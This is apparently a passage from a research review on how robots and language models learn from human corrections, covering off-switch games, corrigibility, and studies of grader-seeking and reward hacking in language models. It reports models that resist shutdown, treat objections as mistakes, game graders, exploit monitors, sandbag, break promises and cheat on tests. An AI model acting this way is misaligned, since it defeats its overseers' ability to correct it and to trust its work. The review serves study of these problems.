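β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the actual push, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. k is the number of independent directions in which the person can push, and λ is a constant that sets the penalty on effort. For example, take k = 2 and λ = 1, and suppose the only known feature is the cup's height. Someone pushes with 5 units of force, 4.8 of them downwards and 1.4 sideways. A downward push of 4.8 would have lowered the cup just as much, so β̂ is 1/(25 − 23.04), or about 0.51. If 3 units point down and 4 point sideways, β̂ falls to 1/(25 − 9), or about 0.06, which suggests that the person was trying to change something other than height.

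Using earlier pushes whose reasons the researchers knew, the robot converts β̂ into a probability p that one of its known features explains the push. It then multiplies the usual change in weights by p, so a push it can't explain changes almost nothing. Ignoring such a correction is usually safer than learning the wrong lesson from it, but it leaves the cup tilted.

In the first tests, 12 people guided a seven-jointed robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's model of their goals included only efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations made the robot highly confident of the right goal. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a goal the model did not include, the robot gave all goals similar probabilities and inferred the lowest values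 of β.

The method failed when people started from a different position. Some of those protecting their clothes now also kept the cup well away from the laptop, and such a demonstration made the robot highly confident that the laptop mattered. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered its confidence only because other people had passed close to the laptop, and the robot still slightly favoured the wrong goal.

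Bobu and colleagues then compared their method with the ordinary update rule in a study with 12 participants. The robot carried a cup too high or held it at the wrong angle, and participants pushed it towards a target path the researchers had shown them. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its path was significantly closer to the target with the new method (p = 0.001), and its weights wandered less (p = 0.0025). When the robot had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. Participants reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but did not rate the robot as understanding them significantly better. The sample was small, and ten of the participants had technical backgrounds.

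Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell whether the robot is missing a goal or has a wrong model of the human. An owner whose hands shake might want the cup lower but push it mostly sideways. The robot would ignore her push even though lowering the cup is already one of the goals it can consider, so giving it more goals would not help. It would need a better model of how she pushes, or several models to choose among. Bobu and colleagues also warn that the more goals a robot can consider, the more likely a wrong one will explain a push well.

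A robot can also ask for help. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, start from the idea that people's demonstrations vary less in the features they control carefully than in those they neglect. Their robot tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. But the robot has to measure a feature to see how much it varies, so this method would not reveal a reason that the robot can't represent at all.

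### Silence as approval

A person watching a robot usually does nothing, and many researchers want robots to learn from that too. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that if people choose not to intervene, the robot's actions were already good enough. They model the decision to take over with the formula

P(intervene) = Φ(value of the person's own action − expected value of the robot's action − c),

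where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and c is the effort of intervening. If c is 1, a person whose action would be 3 points better intervenes 98% of the time, and one whose action would be half a point better does so 31% of the time. The formula is more careful than the slogan, because it implies that people may stay silent when intervening is too much trouble or when they expect the robot to do better than it does. In the simulations, however, the simulated people followed the same formula, so those tests could not show whether real supervisors do.

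The 2025 study by Wang and colleagues suggests that people sometimes intervene when the robot has not erred. Its 60 participants corrected 9.8% of the competent robot's motions that would have succeeded, and 2.0% of such motions by the incompetent robot. A learner that takes every intervention as a sign of error would count these good motions as failures. The damage should be limited, since the corrections still reflect what the task requires.

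The study also found that people left some failures uncorrected, but its figures conflict. It puts the share of missed failures at 11.3% for the incompetent robot and 2.8% for the competent one. The published error rates would imply about 1,290 corrections to the incompetent robot, but people made 1,411. The counts fit much better if the two percentages are swapped, so it is unclear which robot's failures people missed more often. Legible motion, which exaggerates a movement so an observer can guess its target early, had no significant effect on missed or unnecessary corrections.

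Missed failures on this scale would mislead a learner only briefly. Suppose a robot keeps putting plates on the wrong shelf, and it assumes that its owner corrects 95% of wrong placements and 5% of right ones. Each silence multiplies its odds that the shelf is right by 19, and each correction divides them by 19. If the owner corrects 89% of the mistakes, the robot will soon learn that the shelf is wrong. But if she is busy and corrects only 40%, ten placements bring six silences and four corrections on average, and the odds on the wrong shelf rise by a factor of 19², or 361. The odds keep rising as long as she misses more than half of the mistakes. People at home may well miss more than the participants did, who had nothing else to do and thought their pay depended on the robot's success.

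### Late interventions and slow progress

People who do intervene often wait until the motion is nearly over. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm placing blocks. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used the same data and found only 876 corrections in the first nine-tenths of the planned motion, so about three-quarters came in the last tenth. A learner that takes silence as approval would infer that the person approved of nearly all of a motion that they eventually stopped.

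The timing study trained a neural network to predict when people would intervene. The network predicted this better from seven measures of the robot's motion, including direction and smoothness, than from a Boltzmann-style measure of efficiency alone. Timing also helped identify the person's goal from the first moment of a push, except when the analysis included the very latest corrections. It added nothing once the person had let go of the arm, because people usually let go close to the target.

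People may intervene because a robot is making little progress rather than because of a single bad action. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. The robot's actions were about as good when people intervened as when they did not, but its progress had usually stalled or reversed in the steps before an intervention. On held-out data, a rule based on slow progress caught 61% of interventions, and a rule based on bad individual actions caught 45%. Slow progress is far from a full explanation, because only 17.5% of the interventions predicted by the progress rule occurred, compared with 11.4% for the action rule.

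A learner that judges each moment separately can draw the wrong conclusion when its supervisor waits before intervening. Suppose a robot hovers over a cup for nine seconds before its supervisor intervenes in the tenth. The robot assumes that in any one second she would interrupt a bad action 50% of the time and a good one 5% of the time. The intervention multiplies the odds that hovering is bad by 10, but the nine silent seconds multiply them by (0.50/0.95)⁹, or about 0.003, so overall the odds fall by a factor of about 32. After three such interventions they have fallen by a factor of more than 30,000, and the robot has become surer each time that she approves of hovering. It could avoid this entrenchment by judging the ten seconds as a whole.

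Corrections can be poor examples to copy. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that 30% of the stretches in which people took control moved the robot further from success. When people intervened, their actions implied a route to the goal about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for their ordinary demonstrations. Some of this may be because a simulated arm is awkward to steer with a hand controller.

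Q-OIL, the training method in that paper, therefore gives the robot a bonus for trying corrected actions but scores the results by whether the task succeeds. If the robot's value estimates carry the bonus back to earlier moments, however, the robot can wrongly learn that the situations that led to an intervention are valuable. In a simple navigation test, a robot with this flaw got stuck before reaching its goal, rather like the dog that stayed outside to collect praise. Q-OIL avoids the problem by keeping a separate value estimate without the bonus. With a two-armed robot, it succeeded in 50% of attempts to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket and 70% of attempts to pour coffee beans, compared with 0% and 30% for the best competing method.

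Wang and Fitzgerald's method makes weaker assumptions about corrections. It assumes only that the corrected motion was better than the one it replaced, and that the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse before the person stepped in. The second assumption alone was enough to predict the time until the next correction with an average error of about one second, and the method worked about as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data. Wang and Fitzgerald have not yet used it to control a robot, so it is unknown whether people would need to correct such a robot less often.

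## Assistance games and shutdown commands

A robot that misreads an order to stop may leave its overseer with no way to correct it, which is more serious than misreading a push and spilling some coffee. Researchers have studied such orders mainly in assistance games, hoping that a robot unsure of the human's reward would have its own incentive to obey.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot has three choices. It can carry out a plan immediately, which is worth some amount U to the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch. Only the human knows U.

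A rational human allows the plan when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], while the best the robot can expect without asking is max(E[U], 0). The first is never smaller than the second, and it is larger whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

Suppose a robot plans to throw out a pile of old papers. It is 80% confident that its owner wants them gone, which would make the plan worth 10 points. Otherwise she needs one of them, and the plan is worth −20. Throwing them out without asking is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. If the robot asks first, a rational owner stops it only when she needs a paper. Stopping is worth 0, so asking is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average. The robot therefore does 4 points better on average if it asks first and lets her switch it off.

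This works because the owner's decision depends on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing from it, and asking her could do no better than the best choice it could make alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered a human between these extremes, who chooses between the plan (worth U) and the switch (worth 0) with probabilities given by the Boltzmann formula.

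| Owner | Chance she allows a good plan | Chance she allows a bad plan | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | 8.0 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 7.0 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 5.4 |
| β = 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 3.9 |
| Random (β = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.0 |

Asking an owner whose β is 0.05 is worth less than the 4 the robot gets by acting without asking, so it bypasses her. As it grows more confident that the owner wants the papers gone, it also bypasses more reliable owners. At 95% confidence, acting without asking is worth 8.5 and asking an owner with β = 0.2 is worth 8.35.

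For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over its next best choice is

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, and its slope, π′, is how strongly her decision responds to U. P(C) is the probability that she overrules what the robot would have done without her. The second term is what the robot would lose if those interruptions were random. If the human is rational and U has a mean of 1, raising the standard deviation of U from 1 to 2 increases the advantage of waiting from 0.08 to 0.40.

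Sometimes the robot should not wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. Making a robot as unsure as possible does not by itself make it safe, because a robot that learns too little from what it sees can't choose good plans to propose. In their simulations, the resulting loss grew with the number of plans the robot could choose from.

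The original analysis assumed normally distributed beliefs and Boltzmann mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), later work showed that private information can lead even a machine with the right goals to resist shutdown.

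### The case for sometimes disobeying

In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty about the reward is given. A real robot would have to learn about the reward from the orders themselves. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what happens to a robot's obedience as it learns. In its model, a person gives an order at each step, and the robot either follows it or does what it thinks she would prefer.

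They proved that a robot with a correct model of the person never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that it does better unless she is perfectly rational. In the long run, it follows only the orders that are best. If the person is less rational, the robot has more to gain from disobeying, but it takes longer to learn her preferences because her orders are noisier.

These results assume a correct model, so Milli and colleagues also examined wrong ones. A wrong β makes no difference to a robot that picks the maximum-likelihood goal, since the ranking of actions stays the same. In simulations, a robot that lacked some of the features the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot with irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore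 recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders unconditionally (ten in the simulations) and checks whether it would have obeyed each one if that order had been its only evidence. A maximum-likelihood robot should nearly always find that it would have, because some goal usually makes a single order the best one. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is clearly below 100%, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and obeys from then on.

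Suppose a robot knows only how strong each of three cups of coffee is, and it scores each cup by multiplying its strength by a weight. A positive weight favours the strongest cup and a negative weight favours the weakest, so no weight makes the middle cup the single best choice. If the robot's owner orders the middle cup because it is the only one without sugar, her order is a sign that strength isn't all that matters to her.

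In the simulations, robots that used the test did better when features were missing and no worse when none were. But the test can fail to detect a missing feature if a known one would lead to the same orders. The woman who pushed a cup away from her clothes also pushed it away from her laptop, so she would pass the test for as long as the laptop stayed beside her.

### Carey's games

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objected that the theorems about obedience assume the machine's program contains no mistakes, although a shutdown command is most necessary when it does. Carey constructed a series of small games to show what a single mistake can do.

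In each game, a number θ describes what the human wants and is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The machine can take a safe action worth 1 point or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 points if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The machine does not know θ but can learn about it from the human's orders. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the machine believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It then expects either 2 or 54 points, both better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever it learns about θ.

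The sign error and a θ of 1 occur together in 5% of games. Each of these games costs the human 50 points, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if everything else goes perfectly, the average value of the game is

0.50 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

The human would do better not to use the machine at all.

Adding a shutdown button does not help if the machine can decide whether to obey it. Shutting down is worth 0 points, and the faulty machine still expects 2 or 54 from carrying on. Since it thinks carrying on is best for both values of θ, it can explain an order to stop only as a slip, and a slip is equally likely under either value. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so the machine ignores the order but does not become entrenched.

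Carey then makes the machine shut down automatically when told to. The human can now order the safe action every time and press the button if the machine disobeys. A working machine earns 1 point and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9.

This protection fails if the machine can reach its goal without passing the button. A faulty machine takes that route because it expects the human to press the button at least occasionally, and the 50-point losses return. Giving the machine a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly, so the human gains nothing. Carey also tries a reward equal to what the machine would expect from continuing. This works if avoiding the button lowers the machine's expected reward, however slightly. If avoiding the button brings even a small benefit, perhaps because the machine can use the button's parts for something else, the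 machine avoids it.

Carey answers Milli and colleagues' test with another programming mistake. Suppose a machine records two different actions, one good and one bad, as the same action, and performs the bad one whenever it chooses either. During the trial period, the human keeps ordering the good action. The machine predicts every order correctly, so it passes the test of its model and then performs the bad action indefinitely. If the good action was shutting down, the machine will never obey a shutdown command.

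The sign error is an artificial example, and a programmer might well find it before anyone used the machine. The test's failure is more worrying, because the machine checks its model using records that the model has distorted.

### A command that supports a false belief

A small change to Carey's game produces entrenchment. Suppose a kitchen robot starts with even odds that a guest has a nut allergy. Serving a dish with nuts is worth 2 points if she has no allergy and −50 if she has one, and leaving it in the kitchen is worth 1. A programmer entered these values correctly for the biscuits but swapped the 2 and the −50 when entering them for the cake. The robot expects the guest to give the better order 99.5% of the time, and it learns only from her orders.

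The guest is allergic and tells the robot to leave the cake in the kitchen. According to the robot's values, only someone without an allergy would want that, so its odds on "no allergy" rise by a factor of 199 (0.995/0.005), and it becomes 99.5% confident. The robot obeys, so nobody notices a problem. After she refuses the cake three times, the odds are about 7.9 million to 1.

Then the robot offers the biscuits, and she refuses those too. The robot interprets this order correctly and divides its odds by 199, but they are still about 40,000 to 1 in favour of "no allergy". It concludes that she has made a mistake and serves the biscuits. It would do the same after a second refusal and obey only after a third, because her honest orders about the cake have made it so confident that there is no allergy.

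The off-switch formula covers a similar mistake, in which a robot thinks that people are more likely to press the switch when a plan is good. The slope π′ is then negative, so Δ is negative and the robot never waits. If someone manages to press the switch anyway, the robot takes the press as evidence that the plan is good.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) describes a machine that misinterprets an accurate report. A person prefers one of three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2. The machine can manipulate the person, and it thinks this will shift their answer up by one, with 2 becoming 0. After manipulating them, it therefore takes an answer of 1 to mean 0. If the person reports accurately despite the manipulation, the machine draws the wrong conclusion from every answer. Its expected utility is −2/3, compared with 0 for shutting down and 2/3 for leaving the person alone and doing what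 they ask.

### Fully updated deference

A machine can also stop deferring without any sign error, because it has finished learning. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* illustrates this with a machine that considers three possible goals. It begins to pursue the first, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, and concludes that the first goal was wrong and the other two are equally likely.

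Suppose pursuing the right goal is worth 10 points and the best compromise between the two remaining goals is worth 5. If the machine shuts down, the humans will pursue the right goal themselves, less efficiently, and achieve 6, so shutting down is better than the compromise. But the machine could also avoid shutdown, keep watching people until it can identify the right goal, and then pursue it, which is worth nearly 10. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still unsure.

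Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted the same weakness in their game, where the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. They wrote that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

The robot with the pile of papers shows why a robot defers less as it becomes more confident. Once it is 99.9% confident that its owner wants the papers gone, acting at once is worth 9.97 and asking a rational owner is worth 9.99. If she made the wrong decision 1% of the time, asking would be worth only 9.89, so the robot would not ask. This does little harm if the robot is right. But if the owner's real goal is not among those the robot considers, it can become just as confident of a wrong goal, as Berk's theorem predicts, and will then treat her objections as mistakes.

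A designer might try to keep the machine unsure by making it believe it can't learn anything more from people, but Arbital points out that this also removes its reason to defer. The machine defers because it believes people's behaviour reflects the right goal, and if that is so, it can learn the goal by watching them.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) published an exchange about this argument between Stuart Russell, a co-author of the off-switch paper, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that a machine could become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. He said that if the machine's list contained a goal only 0.1% worse than the true one, people would still get nearly everything they wanted. He also argued that "keep observing" is a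 plan, and that an unsure machine would ask permission before carrying it out unless the plan was guaranteed to be harmless.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when it no longer expects to learn anything useful, which can happen well before it is certain. He thinks every learning rule anyone can now write down would lead a machine to goals far from what people value. Even a perfect rule, in his view, would produce a machine that did the right thing but would not let anyone switch it off.

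Astral Codex Ten argues that the main question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people that they cannot correct. Russell is right that uncertainty about the reward doesn't cause the failure. But a designer can rule out the true goal by accident. For example, a robot that has no measure of how close a cup is to someone's clothes gives zero probability to every goal that involves that distance. The best remaining goal may be 0.1% worse or it may be disastrous, and neither side offers a way to find out in advance.

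An agent's certainty about its goal may cause trouble even if the goal is good. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) argues that a capable agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected has an incentive to make overrides less likely. A goal of protecting human welfare would rule out killing people, but it might not rule out influencing the few people who can press the shutdown button.

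### Repeated play, mistakes and the cost of asking

The online essay *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three other assumptions of the off-switch game. A machine is "corrigible" if it accepts correction and shutdown.

The game lasts for only one round, so a machine that shuts down gives up no later opportunities. Suppose instead that there are 100 rounds and two possible plans. The machine proposes the first, and the human tells it to shut down. It correctly concludes that the first plan is bad, but the second might be good and there are 99 rounds left. It therefore treats the command as a rejection of the first plan only, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the second plan in the next.

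The essay fixes this by giving the human a third response, "wait", which rejects the plan without asking the machine to shut down. A rational human who thinks the other plan is worth trying will now say "wait". An order to shut down therefore means that neither plan is worth having, and the machine has no reason to stay on.

The game also assumes a human who makes no mistakes. Suppose a good plan is worth 1 point and a bad one −1, and a machine is 95% confident that its plan is good. It believes the human orders a shutdown for 90% of bad plans and, by mistake, for 10% of good ones. After such an order its confidence falls only to 68%, so it carries on. The essay suggests asking people about small, simple actions, which they can judge more reliably.

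The third assumption is that asking has no downside. A household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be too annoying to use. If asking has a downside, the best policy is to ask only when the answer is likely to matter, so the machine will sometimes act before anyone can stop it. According to the essay, the way its machines fail is somewhat reassuring, because they usually pause or look for more information rather than carry out the plan the human has just rejected.

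A commenter replied that the essay should have focused on misspecification rather than irrationality, because people's mistakes do little harm if a machine knows exactly how they make them. The shutdown example supports this. If the human really does stop 10% of good plans, the plan has a 68% chance of being good after a stop order, and carrying on is the better choice. But if the human stops only 1% of good plans, the chance is about 17%, and the machine should have obeyed. It disobeyed because it assumed the wrong error rate for the human, just as the manager's assistant assumed the wrong error rate for itself.

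The commenter also doubted that small actions are always easy to judge. Sending one bit over an internet connection is about as small as an action can be, but a person asked to approve it would have no idea what it would lead to.

### Putting deference outside the learned reward

If a machine's obedience depends on what it has learned about people, a mistake in its model of them can make it stop obeying. Some recent proposals therefore make deference a separate objective. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives a machine five scores that reward it for waiting for permission, keeping its off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task, in that order of priority. The machine adds the scores using weights that make the first four count for more than the task.

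For example, suppose the value of the task ranges from −10 to 10 and irreversible actions always get the full penalty. Weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores +1 for deference and acting without permission scores −1, a difference of 86 points after weighting. The machine could gain at most 85 points by not waiting: 44 on truth, 21 on caution and 20 on the task. It therefore waits, however sure it is of what the human wants. The second score also discourages the machine from bypassing the button, which is what defeated Carey's automatic shutdown.

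Nayebi proves that small errors in the scores do limited damage. With these weights, the chance that the machine acts without permission, lies or does something irreversible in a single round is at most about 2.3 × (planning error + 4 × scoring error). If it plans perfectly and its total score is never wrong by more than 0.01, the limit is about 9%. Wider gaps between the weights would lower this limit. A looser limit holds over many rounds and for any copies the machine makes of itself.

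However, a sign error like the one in Carey's games is large. If a programmer reversed the sign of the deference score, the total would be off by 86 points and the limit would guarantee nothing. The rules of Nayebi's game also make a shutdown order take effect automatically, so the proof shows that the machine will give people a chance to stop it, but not that it would comply if it could refuse.

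Two other proposals avoid relying on uncertainty about the reward. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an existing goal so that an agent pursuing it will accept changes to the goal. *The Oversight Game* studies when a machine should ask for help from people who have little time to supervise it.

Obedience is useful only if people give the right orders. Carey and Everitt prove that a machine will do no harm on average if it always shuts down when told to, ensures that people ask for a shutdown whenever they need one (a condition they call vigilance), and causes no harm by shutting down. Assistance games meet all three conditions only under restrictive assumptions. Carey and Everitt also describe a method that works whenever some policy can meet the conditions, but applying it directly would require knowing what people value, and a machine with that knowledge would need orders much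 less.

A kitchen robot with Nayebi's priorities would leave the biscuits in the kitchen the first time the guest refused them, but it would still be almost certain that she had no allergy. If it then offered her a sauce containing ground nuts, she might well accept, because the robot would have no reason to mention the nuts. Its truthfulness score penalises false statements but not omissions.

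## Language models trained on grades and debate verdicts

The robots in assistance games learn what people want through a formula that a programmer wrote. A language model has no such formula for working out how likely a low score would be under each of the things its developers might want. It first learns to predict text, and developers then train it to produce outputs that score well with a grader, which may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. In RLHF, the reward model, which predicts people's preferences, usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, but the language model receives only the scores.

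A language model can have beliefs about its grader, in the sense that it has information about how graders behave and acts on it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the training of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. A user asked for an odd number, but stray text beside the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader, disregarded the request and answered 4.

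### Habits and guesses about the grader

A grade can change a model that has no idea a grader exists. A common training rule adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, by

change in weights = α × (R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes output y in reply to prompt x, and the gradient, ∇, points towards weights that would make y more likely. R is the score, b is a typical score for that prompt, and α sets the size of the step. Outputs that score above b become more likely and those that score below b become less likely, whatever the reason for the score.

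The rule also treats the whole output alike. If a model writes some reasoning z and then an answer a,

log π(z, a | x) = log π(z | x) + log π(a | x, z),

so a high score makes the reasoning more likely as well as the answer, even if the reasoning contributed nothing.

Training of this kind may produce a narrow habit, such as marking difficult tests so that the computer skips them. It may also produce a more general tendency to work out what the grader rewards and then do it. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking and measure it by how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. If the grader stops rewarding skipped tests, a model with the habit keeps skipping them, but a reward-seeking model stops once it learns of the change.

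In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI found that o3 reasoned about graders more often as its training went on. They examined versions of the model from before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of outputs in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model may correctly recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards following all of them.

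A model may also take account of graders without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on the model Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. But awareness of a grader isn't the same as reward-seeking. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, a model could think about its graders and then ignore what they want.

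### What an honest penalty can teach

Developers who penalise a model for cheating want it to learn that cheating is wrong. The model could instead learn what the grader checks.

Suppose a coding model sometimes cheats, either by editing the tests or by writing the expected answers into its program. It considers two explanations for its grades. Either its developers object to all cheating and the grader catches 90% of it, or the grader looks only for edited tests, in which case it penalises 95% of edits and 5% of written-in answers. Ten penalties for editing tests multiply the odds of the second explanation by (0.95/0.90)¹⁰, or about 1.7. A single unpenalised written-in answer multiplies them by 0.95/0.10, or 9.5.

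The ten penalties were honest, but they hardly help the model choose between the explanations. The second explanation may even describe the grader accurately. The model goes wrong if it treats the grader's checks as a complete account of what its developers want. A grader that also caught written-in answers would help, because each penalty for such an answer would divide the odds on the second explanation by 18 (0.90/0.05).

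Language models don't carry out this calculation explicitly, and it is hard to tell which lesson they have learned. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared a late version of o3 from before safety training with the version OpenAI released. The results varied greatly between tests. In one, where the model was under pressure to falsify records, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of attempts to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The training appears to have worked in this test, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the model had only stopped writing down its reasoning about graders and oversight.

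In another test, the model had to report honestly that a coding task was impossible. Reasoning about graders fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that a model may more easily adjust its expectations of what a test rewards than adopt the motives its developers intended. In a third test, the model learned that a high score would stop OpenAI from deploying it. As training continued, deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and reasoning about graders rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. Nobody measured whether honest penalties had strengthened a false belief.

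A comment on the forum copy of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* describes something closer to a false belief about the overseer. The commenter says models often reinterpret a scenario until the misaligned action seems to be what the developers wanted. This is an impression from examples of the models' reasoning, and it doesn't establish how the models came to reason this way.

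Penalties often reduce cheating. *Steering RL Training* compared several remedies and found that penalising detected cheating worked better than screening out the outputs that contained it. Even fairly inaccurate monitors helped, although they also made the model worse at coding. In some cases the model learned to exploit the monitor's flaws, as one would expect of a model that has learned what the grader checks.

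### Changing what a model believes about its grader

To measure reward-seeking, researchers need to change a model's beliefs about the grader without changing anything else. Højmark and colleagues did this with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and papers that treat some claim as true. A capable model might disbelieve a description of the grader in its prompt, or suspect a test. The documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI system acting on it, so the model could not copy the behaviour from them.

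Their first attempts used documents about one party's preferences at a time, and failed. In one, they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents saying that European law required a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to obey the law, and adopted the style. A model trying to serve its users could likewise treat a grader's preference as evidence of what the users want, so a change in its behaviour wouldn't reveal whom it was trying to please.

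The researchers therefore put two parties in conflict and trained two copies of each model. One copy read that graders prefer double quotation marks in code and that users prefer single ones, and the other copy read the reverse. Then

grader gap = (rate of double quotes in the first copy) − (rate in the second copy).

The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with users. There were about 9,200 documents for each pair of conflicting claims, half for each party.

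To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap identified the right party for all three. For the version trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 percentage points on one coding feature. The method did less well with the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three other sets of tasks. The researchers think they had not trained that version thoroughly enough.

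They then tested four versions of o3 from successive stages of its training, all before safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late versions, while the gaps between other parties changed comparatively little. The grader's gap clearly grew on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can finish its task only by using the tool. One copy of the model had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other copy had read the reverse.

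| Version of o3 | Broke its promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise after reading that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, rather than honesty, multiplied the odds that the model would break its promise by about 2 in the earlier version and about 68 in the later one. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern. Before reading any documents, the later version had broken its promise nearly as often as it did after reading that the grader rewards finishing. Most of the difference therefore arose because the copy that read about a grader rewarding honesty broke its promise less often. A correction that changed the model's beliefs about the grader might improve its behaviour just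 as much, but perhaps only while the model expected to be graded.

Training a model to cheat also increased its reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in a way that led them to edit the test files. On short programming tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points for the version that cheated. For Kimi K2.5, which had picked up cheating less readily, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing tests, which suggests that both models had learned something broader than that specific behaviour.

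These findings come mostly from short tasks, and the trend over training comes from a single run. Models also sometimes failed to recall the documents while working, so a small gap may mean only that the documents had little effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives another reason for caution. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described cheating on tests as compatible with good behaviour. They expected this belief to let the model learn to cheat without becoming worse in other ways, but the documents did not protect it.

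Højmark and colleagues chose the beliefs themselves, so their experiment doesn't show what a model would come to believe from honest grades. They say in a footnote that models can be mistaken about what graders reward, and that continued training typically reduces such mistakes. This counts against entrenchment, because an entrenched belief would survive further training or grow stronger. The footnote's claim is not an experimental result, but it is plausible, because a model that misjudges its grader loses points and training then changes the model.

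The remark is less reassuring about a model's beliefs about its developers. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that serves the grader behaves the same way as one that serves the developers. Both receive the same scores, so the scores have a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot correct a false belief about what the developers want. More training might make a model with such a belief better at predicting its grader without changing the belief.

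### Honest examples that increased cheating

Training can teach a model something nobody intended even when every grade is correct, as ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout showed in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), a LessWrong forum post. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems, each with several test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only if it cheated by adding a special case to its program for the wrong one. In the prompt, they encouraged it to do this and warned that it would otherwise get no reward, and it cheated in 28% of its solutions.

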